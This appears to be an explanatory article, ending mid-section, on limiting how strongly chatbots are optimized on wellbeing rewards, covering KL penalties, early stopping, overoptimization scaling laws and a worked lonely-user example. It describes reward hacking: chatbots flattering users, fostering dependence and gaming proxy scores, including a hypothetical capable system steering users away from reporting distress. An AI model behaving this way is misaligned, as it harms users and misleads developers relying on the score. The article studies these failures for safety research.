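# Limiting the optimization of chatbot wellbeing rewards: KL penalties, early stopping and quantilization

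## What a wellbeing reward is and why its optimization might be limited

A wellbeing reward is a number that developers use in training a chatbot to approximate how much its replies benefit users. They cannot observe this benefit directly during training because whether a reply helped someone may become clear only weeks later, if at all. Any such number is imperfect, so training a chatbot to increase it may leave users no better off or harm them. For example, flattery, like real help, can raise a measure of contentment.

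One response is to optimize the score less strongly. A developer can subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot moves away from the model it started as (a KL penalty), stop training while the score is still rising (early stopping), or have the chatbot choose at random among its better-scoring replies instead of always giving the top one (quantilization). Researchers disagree about whether these methods protect users and what users lose as a result.

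### How a chatbot learns from a reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible reply to a message, and the chatbot samples its reply from these probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and reward, the rule that assigns these probabilities is called a policy. The reference policy is the model before training on the reward, usually a general-purpose chatbot that already follows instructions.

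The reward often comes from a second model, the reward model. Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), describes the usual way to build one. People see two replies to the same message and pick the better. Developers then fit a model that gives every reply a score r, on the assumption that the scores predict the choices by a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

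P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of one point means people choose the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time, and a gap of two points about 88%. Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Lambert presents the formula as a useful approximation, and a later session of the course, RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, lists the ways it simplifies people's preferences, which change over time, depend on framing, are sometimes circular, and have several dimensions that the reward model reduces to one number.

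Once there is a reward, reinforcement learning can begin. The policy generates replies to a batch of messages, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle may repeat for thousands of steps.

A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the policy unchanged. The system draws n replies, scores them and shows the user the highest-scoring one. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a deployed chatbot that worked this way, using a reward model meant to raise engagement. At n = 1 the score has no influence, and as n grows the chatbot comes closer to always giving the highest-scoring reply the policy can produce. Developers can also train the policy on the selected replies, so that it learns to favor high-scoring replies itself.

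### How far a policy has moved

Optimization pressure, the force with which training pushes the score up, can mean the number of training steps or the number of replies compared. The most common measure is the distance between the new policy and the reference, and the usual yardstick for that is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(new ‖ reference) = Σ p_new(y) × ln[ p_new(y) / p_ref(y) ]

The sum runs over all replies y. The ratio inside the logarithm, called the density ratio, is how many times more likely a reply has become. Suppose there are only two replies, and the reference policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. Training moves the policy to an even split. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or −0.29 + 0.80, which is 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the new policy always gave B, the divergence would be ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats. The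 order of the policies matters, and swapping them in the first calculation gives 0.37 nats. The divergence is also an average over the new policy's replies, so a large change in the probability of a rare reply may have little effect on it.

Nobody can list every reply a real chatbot might give, so practitioners estimate the KL divergence from samples. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert explains that they draw replies from the new policy, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the difference. They watch this estimate during training, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

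A KL penalty turns the measurement into a restraint. Training then maximizes

average score − β × KL(new ‖ reference)

where the developer chooses β. The ideal solution has a simple form: multiply each reply's reference probability by e^(score/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If B scores one point more than A in the two-reply case, β = 1 raises B from 10% to 23%, and β = 0.25 raises it to 86%.

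Developers now rely less on the KL penalty. The researchers who first applied RLHF to language models adjusted β during training to keep each run at a chosen KL distance from the original model. Later practice settled on a small fixed β, and according to Lambert, the 2026 recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no KL penalty. He attributes this partly to heavy training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where rewards are much less prone to overoptimization, the stage at which further gains in the score lower the true objective. Wellbeing has no checkable answers, so this reason for dropping the penalty does not apply to it.

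### What developers score, and what the scores leave out

The easiest signal to collect is what users already do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot. About 0.1% of replies receive one. They trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart, using a million examples in which hearts were oversampled to a tenth of the data. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts from live users. Hearts are concentrated in conversations involving emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, often as a warm way to end the conversation. Users seldom give one to a refusal, even a proper one. Han and colleagues warn that the score on its own mainly captures positive tone. They chose hearts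 partly because people who give more of them are more likely to be active in their second week, but continued activity can also reflect dependence on the chatbot.

Other behavioral signals have the same gap. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a set of models that predict users' reactions. The developers kept two, which predict whether a user will continue the conversation and whether they will give a thumbs up. They used these models only to select training examples, and they consider the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

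Asking people how they feel is more direct. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) bases its reward on a single survey question. After half-hour video conversations with one another, people rated how positive or negative their feelings were during the conversation. A language model then divides each rating among the other speaker's utterances, and a reward model learns to predict those shares from text. The average conversation had 159 turns, so the reward depends heavily on the language model's guess about which turns led to the rating. The ratings also cover only feelings during the call, and none of them concerns a chatbot, since both speakers were human.

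Surveys are slow, so some developers simulate the user instead. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays a person with a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply the simulator updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and the final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the whole dialogue. Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because the simulator derives each change by set reasoning steps, and they report that the score correlates strongly with an established psychological questionnaire on relationships. But a language model still does the reasoning, and the conversation lasts at most ten turns. *EIBench* (2026) adds a reward for every turn that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, though willingness to engage would rise with dependence as well as with trust.

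Expert rubrics replace the user's verdict with a professional's. A rubric, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) defines it, breaks the quality of a reply into explicit criteria. A language model judges each one, and a formula combines the results into a single reward, so the reward can be no more reliable than the model's judgments. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) applies this idea to a clinical interview. It rewards diagnostic accuracy and rapport together and subtracts heavily for safety failures. It expects a reward for empathy alone to produce an agent that validates patients but fails to diagnose them. Even a careful rubric can contain loopholes or omit a bad habit that appears only once training has begun, and *CARE* (2026) identifies both faults. Experts also disagree with each other. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses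 in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who rated the model's replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI uses detailed guides to good and bad behavior to teach and test the model, though it does not describe them as a reward.

### The short horizon

Most of these scores cover only the conversation itself, a limitation that Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) criticize in *Position*, a paper that calls for language models optimized for users' well-being. They define well-being as the extent to which an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer run, rather than improving their mood. Mood and well-being can differ in either direction. An athlete in training may be uncomfortable but better off for it, while a smoker enjoys a harmful habit.

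Anderson and colleagues trace the problem first to the comparison label. Raters can answer "Which response is better?" on the spot, but their answers favor whatever soothes the user at that moment, often agreement with the user's account of things. Commercial measures such as retention also favor soothing responses. The outcomes that matter arrive late and are hard to collect, so training relies on whatever signal is plentiful. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about mixed romantic signals. Answering "They're probably just busy" is harmless once, but repeating it over several weeks can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation. Scores for single turns miss this harm, as do tests that cover only one session.

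They cite experiments in which people readily took personal advice from AI without any gain in well-being, and in which flattering models made people more dependent and less inclined to act for others' benefit. This evidence supports their claim that approval is a poor guide to benefit. It more weakly supports the claim that preference training causes the whole gap between approval and benefit, since well-being might not improve even after good advice.

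OpenAI has publicly accepted part of the diagnosis. It published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025) a few months after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It promised to measure long-term usefulness better. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Returning is a sign of usefulness when someone has a new problem, but not when they return because the chatbot has taken the place of friends. The statement sets out goals but doesn't give the formula for any training reward.

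### A lonely user

We can compare the limits using a small invented example. A user writes that they have nobody to talk to, and the chatbot has three possible replies. The plain reply lists ways to meet people. The attentive reply asks what has happened and helps the user think of someone to call. The flattering reply tells the user that no friend could understand them as well as the chatbot does, and invites them to come back whenever they feel low.

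| Reply | Probability under the reference policy | Score | True effect on the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Attentive | 29% | 1 | +1 |
| Flattering | 1% | 2 | −5 |

The reference policy earns an average score of 0.31. Its average true effect is 0.29 × 1 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.24, so the user gains a little. A policy that perfectly maximizes the score always flatters, which scores 2 but has an effect of −5 on the user. The best available policy always gives the attentive reply, which has an effect of +1.

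The score is accurate for the 99% of replies that are plain or attentive, so a developer who checked a few dozen ordinary conversations would probably find nothing wrong with it. The KL divergence from the reference is 1.24 nats for a policy that always gives the attentive reply and 4.61 nats for one that always flatters. These values depend on the invented probabilities, and the second would be much smaller if the reference chatbot already flattered 20% of the time.

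### Three views of a limit

People who have thought about such limits disagree on two factual questions: how wellbeing scores fail in chatbots trained on them, and whether a developer can tell how far to optimize them.

Those who favor a limit expect it to protect users. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats such limits as the normal guard against a model learning too much from one reward and drifting too far from the capable general model it began as. On this view, the score is most trustworthy for the kinds of reply the reference policy already gives, and the harm comes from replies that are very different. A policy that stays close to the reference can therefore gain much of the benefit, which in the example means more attentive replies and little flattery. Some who hold this view also want a proof, under stated assumptions, that a particular stopping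 point or way of choosing replies will keep the true effect from falling below some floor.

Skeptics argue that distance from the reference policy is the wrong thing to limit. A policy can stay close to the reference on average while shifting a little probability onto rare replies with enormous scores. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under an exponential distribution, training can raise the average score a great deal with only a small increase in KL divergence and no benefit to users. Limiting distance also doesn't correct a score that is wrong for everyday replies. Han and colleagues used a KL penalty and still saw gaming, which is behavior that raises the score without serving what the score stands for.

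A third group objects that a limit restricts how much the policy changes, regardless of whether the change is good. It therefore holds back attentive replies along with flattering ones, and the lonely user still receives the plain reply most of the time. Lambert reports a similar drawback in a different task, training agents to operate a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, and the developers removed it. This group's remedy is a better reward. Anderson and colleagues, who object to what developers reward rather than to how strongly they optimize it, want training to draw on what happens to people after the conversation ends.

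## The case for a limit: true reward rises, then falls

The case for a limit assumes that as training increases a wellbeing reward, the true benefit to users rises at first, then levels off and falls. If so, a partly optimized chatbot would serve users better than either an untrained or a fully optimized one. The mathematics of the KL penalty shows when to expect this pattern. Experiments since 2022 have found it in language models, but they used another model in place of the person who is supposed to benefit.

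### The policy that a KL penalty aims for

With s(y) for the score of reply y, the objective under a KL penalty is

Σ p(y) s(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[ p(y) / p_ref(y) ]

Because s(y) equals β × ln e^(s(y)/β), the two sums merge into one:

−β Σ p(y) ln[ p(y) / (p_ref(y) e^(s(y)/β)) ]

The products p_ref(y) e^(s(y)/β) don't add up to one, so they are not yet a policy. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a policy p*, and the objective becomes β ln Z − β KL(p ‖ p*). The first term is the same whatever the developer does. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when p equals p*. The best policy is therefore

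p*(y) = p_ref(y) e^(s(y)/β) / Z

The penalty multiplies the odds of one reply against another by e^(score gap/β). A large β leaves the odds almost unchanged, while a small β lets even a modest score gap dominate.

In the example of the lonely user, the plain, attentive and flattering replies score 0, 1 and 2. Writing x for e^(1/β), their weights before rescaling are 0.70, 0.29x and 0.01x². The average true effect on the user is

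(0.29x − 0.05x²) / (0.70 + 0.29x + 0.01x²)

The benefit from attentive replies grows with x and the harm from flattering ones grows with x², so the harm is smaller than the benefit at first but eventually exceeds it.

| β | Plain | Attentive | Flattering | Average score | True effect | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 2 | 58% | 40% | 2.3% | 0.44 | 0.284 | 0.03 |
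| 1.5 | 54% | 43% | 2.9% | 0.49 | 0.288 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 4.7% | 0.60 | 0.268 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 0.95 | −0.17 | 0.69 |

The true effect peaks near β = 1.5, where it is only a fifth larger than the original benefit. By β = 0.86 (0.21 nats), the benefit has fallen back to its original level, and below β = 0.57 (about 0.52 nats), the chatbot does net harm. The score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

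### When a little optimization helps

Whether the true effect rises at all depends on the covariance between the score and the true effect under the reference policy. This covariance is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which for the lonely user is 0.19 − 0.31 × 0.24, or about 0.12. When β is very large, the true effect changes by roughly the covariance divided by β, so the first small step helps if the covariance is positive.

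The result depends on how often the reference chatbot already flatters the user. If it did so 3% of the time instead of 1%, and gave the attentive reply 27% of the time, the covariance would be −0.07 and any amount of optimization would leave the user worse off. The case for a limit therefore assumes that, among the replies the reference chatbot already gives, higher scores on the whole go with greater benefit.

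An imperfect score can also be harmless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every reply still ranks the replies correctly, so picking the top one never lowers the true reward on average. Drawing on earlier work on best-of-n, Wahi lists four ways true reward can change as optimization pressure grows: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. Early stopping suits the second case, but in the fourth it could leave the chatbot where its true reward is lowest.

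### Finding the peak with a gold reward

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but it doesn't specify how much optimization this takes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this in detail for language models. Tracking true human preferences through many training runs would have required too many human labels, so they used a large reward model in place of a human and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments as proxies and trained the policy only on those proxies, which let them check the gold reward at any point in training.

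The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and came from the work on InstructGPT, an early chatbot trained to follow instructions. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of replies, and the higher-scoring reply in each pair was labeled as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

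One of their samples shows how selecting replies with a weak proxy can lower the gold reward. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among 10 replies, and that answer had a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100 replies, the top-scoring one was a sentence about a tornado. Its proxy score was almost four times as high, but its gold reward was −0.34. Among 30,000 replies, the top-scoring one had a good gold reward again. Results for single questions are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

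Gao and colleagues described these averages with two formulas. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy. With R for the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, they found

best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method, and b is unrelated to the penalty β. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly overoptimization lowers it.

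Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gain returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. The decline after the peak is more gradual under reinforcement learning, and a developer who overshoots slightly loses little reward. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the researchers chose it because alternatives fitted worse.

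For best-of-n the KL follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues settled on their best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats), and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). It is therefore unlikely that they merely fitted a flexible curve to existing data. The expression for KL is exact when no two replies tie and, as Wahi notes, an upper bound otherwise.

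Larger proxies and more labels raised the peak gold reward, but below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many labels helped, but repeating the same labels four times did not. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

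### Distance means different things for different methods

These experiments don't establish a safe KL limit in nats, because the same KL can reflect different amounts of optimization under different training methods. With reinforcement learning, both the rise in true reward and its later fall came at far higher KL than with best-of-n, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare optimization across methods.

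In the three-reply example, a chatbot that draws five replies and keeps the highest-scoring one flatters 4.9% of the time and gives the attentive reply 78% of the time. Its true effect is 0.54 at a KL of 0.62 nats, compared with about −0.09 for a KL-penalized policy at the same KL. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the replies and can make none of them more than n times as likely, whereas the KL-penalized policy also depends on how far ahead the flattering reply scores. The KL-penalized policy has, by construction, the highest average score possible at its KL, which is a disadvantage where the score is wrong.

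### Why the gold reward turns down

Random noise in the proxy explains only part of the pattern. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting high-scoring replies then partly selects for lucky noise. On average, each extra point of score adds a fraction of a point of true reward, equal to the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the reward and noise variances. If the variances are equal, that fraction is one half. The true reward therefore keeps rising with the score, but this result no longer holds when the noise is heavy-tailed.

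Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. The researchers had seen this problem in other experiments.

This explanation fits the view that harm comes mainly from replies far from the reference, but Gao and colleagues inferred it from the shape of their curves and did not test it separately. They did not expect to capture deliberate manipulation of the reward model by a policy, because their models were too weak for that. They warned that their laws might break down for stronger models.

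### A penalty that works like early stopping

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of various strengths, the gold reward at a given KL stayed the same. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference, with the same gold reward that an unpenalized run had at that distance. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.

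At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold reward. As in the three-reply case, the policy had found a more efficient way to increase the proxy score. Because the penalty only widened the gap between proxy and gold, the researchers set it to zero in their other experiments. They cautioned that the result could depend heavily on training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves from the most recent policy, which slows the drift from the original model even without an explicit penalty.

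If the result holds more widely, developers can choose between a penalty and early stopping largely for convenience. A penalty can hold the policy at a chosen distance for as long as training continues, while early stopping requires someone to end the run in time. Either way, the developer must know roughly where true reward peaks. Unlike a penalty of arbitrary strength, some stopping rules come with a guarantee under stated assumptions.

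Later researchers have looked for something better than penalizing distance from the original model. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that a KL penalty slows training and limits what the policy can learn. They suspect that policies often game the score by exploiting narrow spikes in it, such as an odd format that makes an AI judge accept a wrong answer. Their method penalizes how sharply the average score responds to small changes in the policy's parameters, and it beat a KL penalty across their experiments. The theory behind the method does not rule out broad regions where the score is wrong. Flattery may well be such a region, since there are many ways to flatter and a contentment score would reward most of them.

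The KL penalty also does not fix the faulty score. For this reason, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and proposes correcting the reward instead. A hedge is still worth having when nobody knows how to correct the reward, which seems to be true of wellbeing rewards today.

### The same curve without a reward model, and in newer models

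Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO) or a related method. These methods start from the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, in which the best policy multiplies reference probabilities by e^(score/β), and solve it for the score. The score of a reply then equals β ln[p(y)/p_ref(y)] plus a constant. Developers can substitute this expression into the formula that predicts people's choices and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

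Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment methods do not remove the problem. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three of these methods and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people. As the allowed KL grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Under loose limits, most runs did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence that the win rate rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

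The reason for the decline may be different here. Preference data cover a tiny part of all possible replies, and the training objective barely constrains the rest. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with three replies and two contradictory judgments, one preferring the first reply to the second and the other the reverse. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two replies satisfies the objective perfectly, but so does a policy that always gives the third, which nobody judged. In a wellbeing dataset, that third reply could be a way of treating users that no rater had considered.

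Model size also mattered more than it had in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest hardly did so at all under one of the three training methods. In direct training the policy is in effect its own reward model, so a weak policy is also optimized against a weak reward model.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, found the same rise and fall in newer models and on tasks that, like wellbeing, have no checkable answer. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI safety. A stronger Claude model stood in for an expert whose feedback is scarce, and a copy of the model being trained graded most of the work. The expert's score rose, then fell within a few hundred training steps, and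 the turning point varied considerably between runs.

They also measured how much improvement stopping at the peak preserves. Training on the expert's score raised that score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. Training on the weak grader and stopping at the last checkpoint before the decline achieved 8% of that gain for stories and 39% for plans. Stopping kept the models from getting worse but could not make up for the grader's weaker judgment. Even the runs on the expert's score had to end early, because the models eventually collapsed into repetitive output.

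A better approach was to pause training, collect new expert feedback on the model's current work, use it to improve the grader, and then continue. When Ye and Benton did this, the story writer recovered about 80% of the possible gain with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments than direct training needed, and the planner recovered all of it with 10 times fewer. Graders trained on the expert's written reasons stayed reliable much longer than those trained only on its scores. In simulations with a gold reward, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found less overoptimization with each round of new labels, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. For wellbeing, each round would also be slow, because a developer must wait a month to learn how users are doing a month later.

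### How far a given number of labels can take a policy

A KL budget is a fixed cap on the KL divergence from the reference policy. Lambert notes that much RLHF research concerns how to use one. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how large the budget should be when the score is based on a limited number of human comparisons.

They start from a deliberately simple model. Each possible reply has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A message makes each reply relevant with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of replies, chosen without knowing the rewards, and a KL budget of K nats. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards. Then no policy, however the developer uses the comparisons, can improve the average true reward by more than

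σ × √( 2 min[ K, log(1 + 2pM) ] )

The smaller of the two quantities sets the ceiling, and the proof treats them separately.

The part about K uses a general inequality. For any quantity f, its average under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence from the old one plus the logarithm of the old average of e^f. Aouad and colleagues take f to be t times the gain in reward, for any positive t. They assume that rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The square root that Gao and colleagues found by experiment thus follows from the assumption of normal rewards.

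The part of the bound that depends on M reflects how much the developer can learn from M comparisons. These involve at most 2M different replies, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant to a new message. The comparisons give no information about any other reply, so choosing one brings no expected gain. The developer can at best pick the top reply among the 2pM, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows only like σ√(2 log N). Noisy labels do not raise the bound. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound, so it cannot be lowered by more than that factor.

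Their advice to let the cap K grow like log(pM) follows from the two parts. A smaller cap leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger one risks fitting the proxy's mistakes. The cap grows very slowly, by only 0.7 nats each time the data doubles. If every reply is relevant (p = 1), 1,000 comparisons give a cap of log(2,001), or 7.6 nats, and 100,000 give 12.2. That hundredfold increase in labels raises the largest possible gain from 3.9σ to 4.9σ, about a quarter. If 1% of replies are relevant, the two caps are 3.0 and 7.6 nats.

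To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then measured the highest gold reward each could achieve on 128 new messages with 8,192 candidate replies per message. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. The pattern persisted when they added noise that flipped a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-n with the exponential reweighting that KL-penalized training is meant to produce.

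This is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because plain log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well (99.0%). The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the distance at which it occurs, so they support the advice about K only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues reweighted samples from a fixed model and did no reinforcement learning. They leave policy training and tests with human preferences to future work.

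Under the formula, a developer who carefully followed up with 1,000 pairs of users could get almost four fifths of the gain that 100,000 pairs would permit. But a reward model has to be able to extract the information in those labels, and the reward models of Gao and colleagues learned almost nothing from fewer than 2,000 comparisons. A developer with few wellbeing labels may therefore need to be far more cautious than the formula suggests.

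Staying within the cap also doesn't guarantee safety. In the three-reply example, the chatbot does net harm once it is more than about half a nat from the reference, and a policy that always flatters is only 4.61 nats away, well inside a cap of 7.6. The theorem bounds how much true reward a developer could gain from honest comparisons of true reward, and it gives no guarantee if the comparisons favor flattery. It also doesn't imply that true reward will fall. With a proxy that makes ideal use of honest comparisons, true reward would level off once the information in them ran out. The decline in the experiments comes from the errors of real, imperfectly trained proxies.

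### Capable systems and long-run outcomes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) take the case for a limit to its extreme. They study objectives that judge a system only by the outcomes it produces, and ask how much a designer must specify before a highly capable system can safely maximize such an objective.

Marklund and colleagues compare a policy that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes with an extremely capable system that maximizes an arbitrary objective. The first achieves little and does little damage, like a robot with an untrained neural network that falls over and stays there. The second is far more dangerous because it can reshape the world to suit a goal that nobody holds. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the performance of these two.

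Marklund and colleagues' main theorem sets a minimum on the information about the designer's wishes that a safe objective must contain. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, and the second is one divided by the highest probability with which a capable system could bring about any particular outcome. If a system can achieve each safe outcome only one time in a million, the designer needs about a million safe outcomes as fallbacks. The researchers suggest that, for an AI that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the fallbacks would multiply this by millions or billions.

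They then prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law, about a policy that maximizes λ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from a harmless starting policy. Here λ is equivalent to 1/β. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some positive λ do better than the harmless policy alone, provided that the harmless options differ at all in true value. The covariance in the three-reply example makes this plausible, because a very small λ helps whenever the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated among the available options, and a designer needs few bits to arrange that. The law shows only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. It doesn't identify them, and it doesn't apply to every wellbeing score that a developer might already have.

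The main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Human wellbeing is more regular than that, since being lonely in one possible future is similar to being lonely in another. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal value and argue that the minimum information needed may still be enormous. Their argument depends on the groups being hard to reach. If one group were as broad as "the user has someone to talk to", a capable system could often reach it, and the minimum would be much smaller.

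Current chatbots are far from the idealized optimizer in the theorem, but the argument still bears on how developers choose a reward. The long-run reward that Anderson and colleagues favor is closer to true wellbeing than a thumbs up, but it is also based on outcomes, so a more capable chatbot would have more ways to raise it that nobody foresaw, such as steering users away from situations in which they would report feeling bad. Switching to a reward like this could therefore make a limit more necessary.

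### From a gold model to a person's life

In all these experiments, a model stands in for the person who would benefit. The gold reward is a number that a neural network computes from text, so researchers can measure it at any time and as often as they want. Gao and colleagues measure the gap between a proxy and the labels it was trained on. They acknowledge that their setup cannot detect a second gap, between those labels and what people actually want.

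For wellbeing, the second gap may be the larger one. Suppose the gold reward in the three-reply example were the user's own rating at the end of the conversation, and users rated flattery at 2, as the proxy does. Proxy and gold would then agree perfectly, and an experiment would find no overoptimization at any distance. The true effect on the user would still peak near β = 1.5 and turn negative below β = 0.57. A developer who trained on hearts and checked the policy against new hearts would be in this position. Even with a million labels, enough for a cap of 14.5 nats at p = 1, all the optimization this allows would go toward pleasing users in the moment.

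The general argument still holds despite this objection, because the formula for the KL-penalized optimum applies whatever the score stands for. Whenever a score tracks true benefit among common replies but badly overrates a few rare ones, a small amount of optimization will help and a large amount will hurt. In the experiments, learned rewards often fit this pattern, across several training methods and four years of models. The particular numbers do not transfer, since the location of the peak changed with the proxy, the data and the method, and no study here measured it for a person's wellbeing.

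These studies also score only single pieces of writing, such as a summary or a short story, whereas a lonely user may return every day. At β = 1.5, the best setting for a single reply, the chatbot flatters 2.9% of the time instead of 1%, so someone who writes 100 such messages would get the flattering reply about three times rather than once. If the harm grows faster than the number of flattering replies, as it may with dependence, the best setting for a regular user is closer to the reference than the table suggests.

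## Early stopping with a guarantee against decline

Gao and colleagues found the peak of true reward by checking a gold reward throughout training, but a developer with a wellbeing score has no gold reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that doesn't need one. The developer tracks how fast the score rises as the policy's behavior changes. The developer must also know in advance a limit on how far the score and the true objective can disagree. If that limit is correct, true reward never falls during training.

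### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Karwowski and colleagues describe a task as a series of states in which a policy chooses actions. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. For each state s and action a, they add up how often the policy reaches s and takes a, giving later steps less weight:

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t × P(state s and action a at step t)

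The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the third reply in a conversation counts 0.81 times as much as the first. The full list of these numbers, one for each state and action, is the policy's occupancy measure. Multiplying each entry by the reward for its state and action and adding the results gives the total reward.

A policy's list of numbers can be treated as a point, with one coordinate for each pair of state and action. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a cube. Its corners are the policies that never randomize. With one message and three possible replies, the polytope is a triangle, and a policy's coordinates are the probabilities it gives to the three replies.

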